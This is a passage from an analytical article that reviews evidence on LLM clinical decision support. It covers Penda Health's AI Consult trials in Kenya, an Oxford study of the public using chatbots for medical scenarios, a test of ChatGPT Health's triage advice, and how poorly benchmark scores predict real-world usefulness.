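| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The main results are those from March onward, and all four reductions in that period are statistically significant. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits lowers the error rate by 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, the rate was about 57% without the tool and 49% with it, so the physicians still found a treatment error in about half the visits where the clinician had AI Consult.

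Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians for more detail. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examined patients carefully but wrote little down would have looked worse than one who wrote everything down. This could explain much of the large drop in history-taking errors, but is a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions.

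The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their kappa was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this tends to hide real differences between groups, so it doesn't undermine the finding that errors fell.

The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered.

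Patients' behavior can be a misleading measure. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek further care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drug they came for.

Visits also took longer with the tool. The median was 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the other group.

### How much depended on rollout and training

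In the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little to make sure they acted on it. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, and the rate was similar in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them to clinicians. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound, so the clinicians either weren't seeing them or weren't acting on them.

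Penda then appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to help the others, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The AI group's rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

Some of the obstacles had been technical. The model responded slowly when many clinicians used it at once, until engineers cut the average wait to less than three seconds. It also recommended tests that Penda's clinics couldn't do, until Penda changed the prompt. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for advice about the prescription, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

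In the first month, an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but the software did not display red alerts reliably then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its score on any benchmark would have been the same in February as in April. Yet the reduction in treatment errors grew from about 4% to about 13%. Part of that change may be chance, because the margins of error overlap and the reduction in test-ordering errors was slightly larger in the first month. The effect of the coaching also can't be separated from the effects of better software or simple practice. But a hospital has to provide all of these itself, whichever model it buys.

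### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

A second study at Penda focused on patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial. AI Consult still used GPT-4o.

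The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favors the tool. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show a benefit.

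The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool but lower after adjustment, probably because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 24, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics do worse than at others, the raw comparison is misleading. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was not statistically significant and appears only in the adjusted figure.

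The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a smaller benefit takes far more patients. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average failure rate and d is the difference to be detected. Suppose AI Consult reduced treatment failures by 13%, as it had reduced treatment errors in the first study. The rate would fall from 2% to 1.74%, so p is 0.0187, d is 0.0026, and n is about 43,000. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and the researchers allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5. The two groups together would then need about 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000.

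The quality of the clinicians' work did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test, or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients.

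The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so clinicians would probably respond similarly in ordinary practice. A more accurate model would have had little effect on the alerts that clinicians disregarded.

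Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with the tool. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas visits in the first study were longer with the tool.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some of the benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. His heart was beating fast, so AI Consult prompted her to check it, and she heard a sound that turned out to come from a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, the trial's main measure might well have counted him as recovered once his cold got better.

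Both studies took place in one private network that already audited its clinicians' work, which may have left less room for improvement than elsewhere. Their results may not apply to a US hospital with different staff and a much newer model.

### When the public asks for advice

In Penda's clinics, a trained person wrote the notes and judged the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested people's use of LLMs without that help. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any other source they would normally use at home.

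When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge, did better than the people using models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing care.

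In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, some 26 percentage points less often than when they saw the whole scenario. One reason is that people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information.

The rest of the loss came afterward, when people had seen a relevant condition on the screen but left it out of their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 39% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones from the suggestions.

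Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The three models are also old. A newer model may ask about missing symptoms more often, but it's less clear that it would help people choose among its suggestions.

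Professionals can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians who used a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, found failures unrelated to how patients describe their symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) explains that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians judged how urgent each one was. The researchers presented every scenario in 16 variations, such as with a relative who played down the symptoms or a patient without insurance, for a total of 960 conversations. The test took place within weeks of the product's launch in January 2026, and Mount Sinai's announcement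 doesn't name the underlying model.

AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency and recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes. However, Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In an asthma case, it advised waiting even though its explanation listed early signs of respiratory failure.

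Its messages about a suicide crisis line were also unreliable, appearing more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

The 52% is less precise than a figure from 960 independent conversations would be, because only some of the 60 scenarios are emergencies and the 16 variations of each one are closely related. Ramaswamy and colleagues also chose the mix of cases, so the figure is not the share of real emergencies that the product misses. Still, doctors wrote complete descriptions for these cases, and a frightened patient would probably provide less information.

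Anthropic suggests using Claude for a closely related task, sorting patients' messages by urgency, which its launch benchmarks don't cover.

### Do benchmark scores predict results in use?

Anthropic justified its choice of benchmarks by saying that detailed simulations correlate most closely with real-world usefulness. Bean and colleagues tested a similar idea directly in the Oxford study. They collected medical exam questions on the same topics as their ten scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model. This gave 30 pairs of scores, one for each combination of model and scenario. The exam score was higher in 26 of the 30, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

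The researchers then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients in place of the human participants. These simulated users got better results than the real ones and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

In a narrow sense, this supports Anthropic, since the simulation predicted real results slightly better than the exam. But a weak correlation does little to help a hospital choose a model. The evidence is also limited. With 30 pairs, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.36 and 0.36. The study also compared only three models, so it is better evidence of which scenarios caused trouble than of which model is best.

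Bean and colleagues simulated people, who are hard to imitate, whereas MedAgentBench simulates a record system. Real record systems are also software, so an agent's searches and orders may carry over fairly well, and the benchmark's results could predict how often an agent retrieves the right lab value in a hospital. Because the benchmark includes no clinician, its results can't predict whether one will read the answer.

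Simulations of work with medical records can also give conflicting results, as they did for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, so they can't all closely predict how useful a model is.

A proper test of Anthropic's claim would put several models into similar clinics, with the same software and training, and compare the clinics' results with the models' benchmark scores. It would need quite a few models, because the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 with five models, or 0.63 with ten, to be statistically significant. If the benchmark were as close to saturation as MedAgentBench, the models' scores would be too similar to predict much.

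Such a study would be expensive, but a hospital can do a smaller version with a single model. It can run Claude silently on its own cases, as Penda did with AI Consult in the group that couldn't see the alerts, and compare its output with the staff's decisions. That would test the model on local records and rules before anyone relied on it. To learn whether staff use the advice well, the hospital would still have to show it to some of them and measure the difference.
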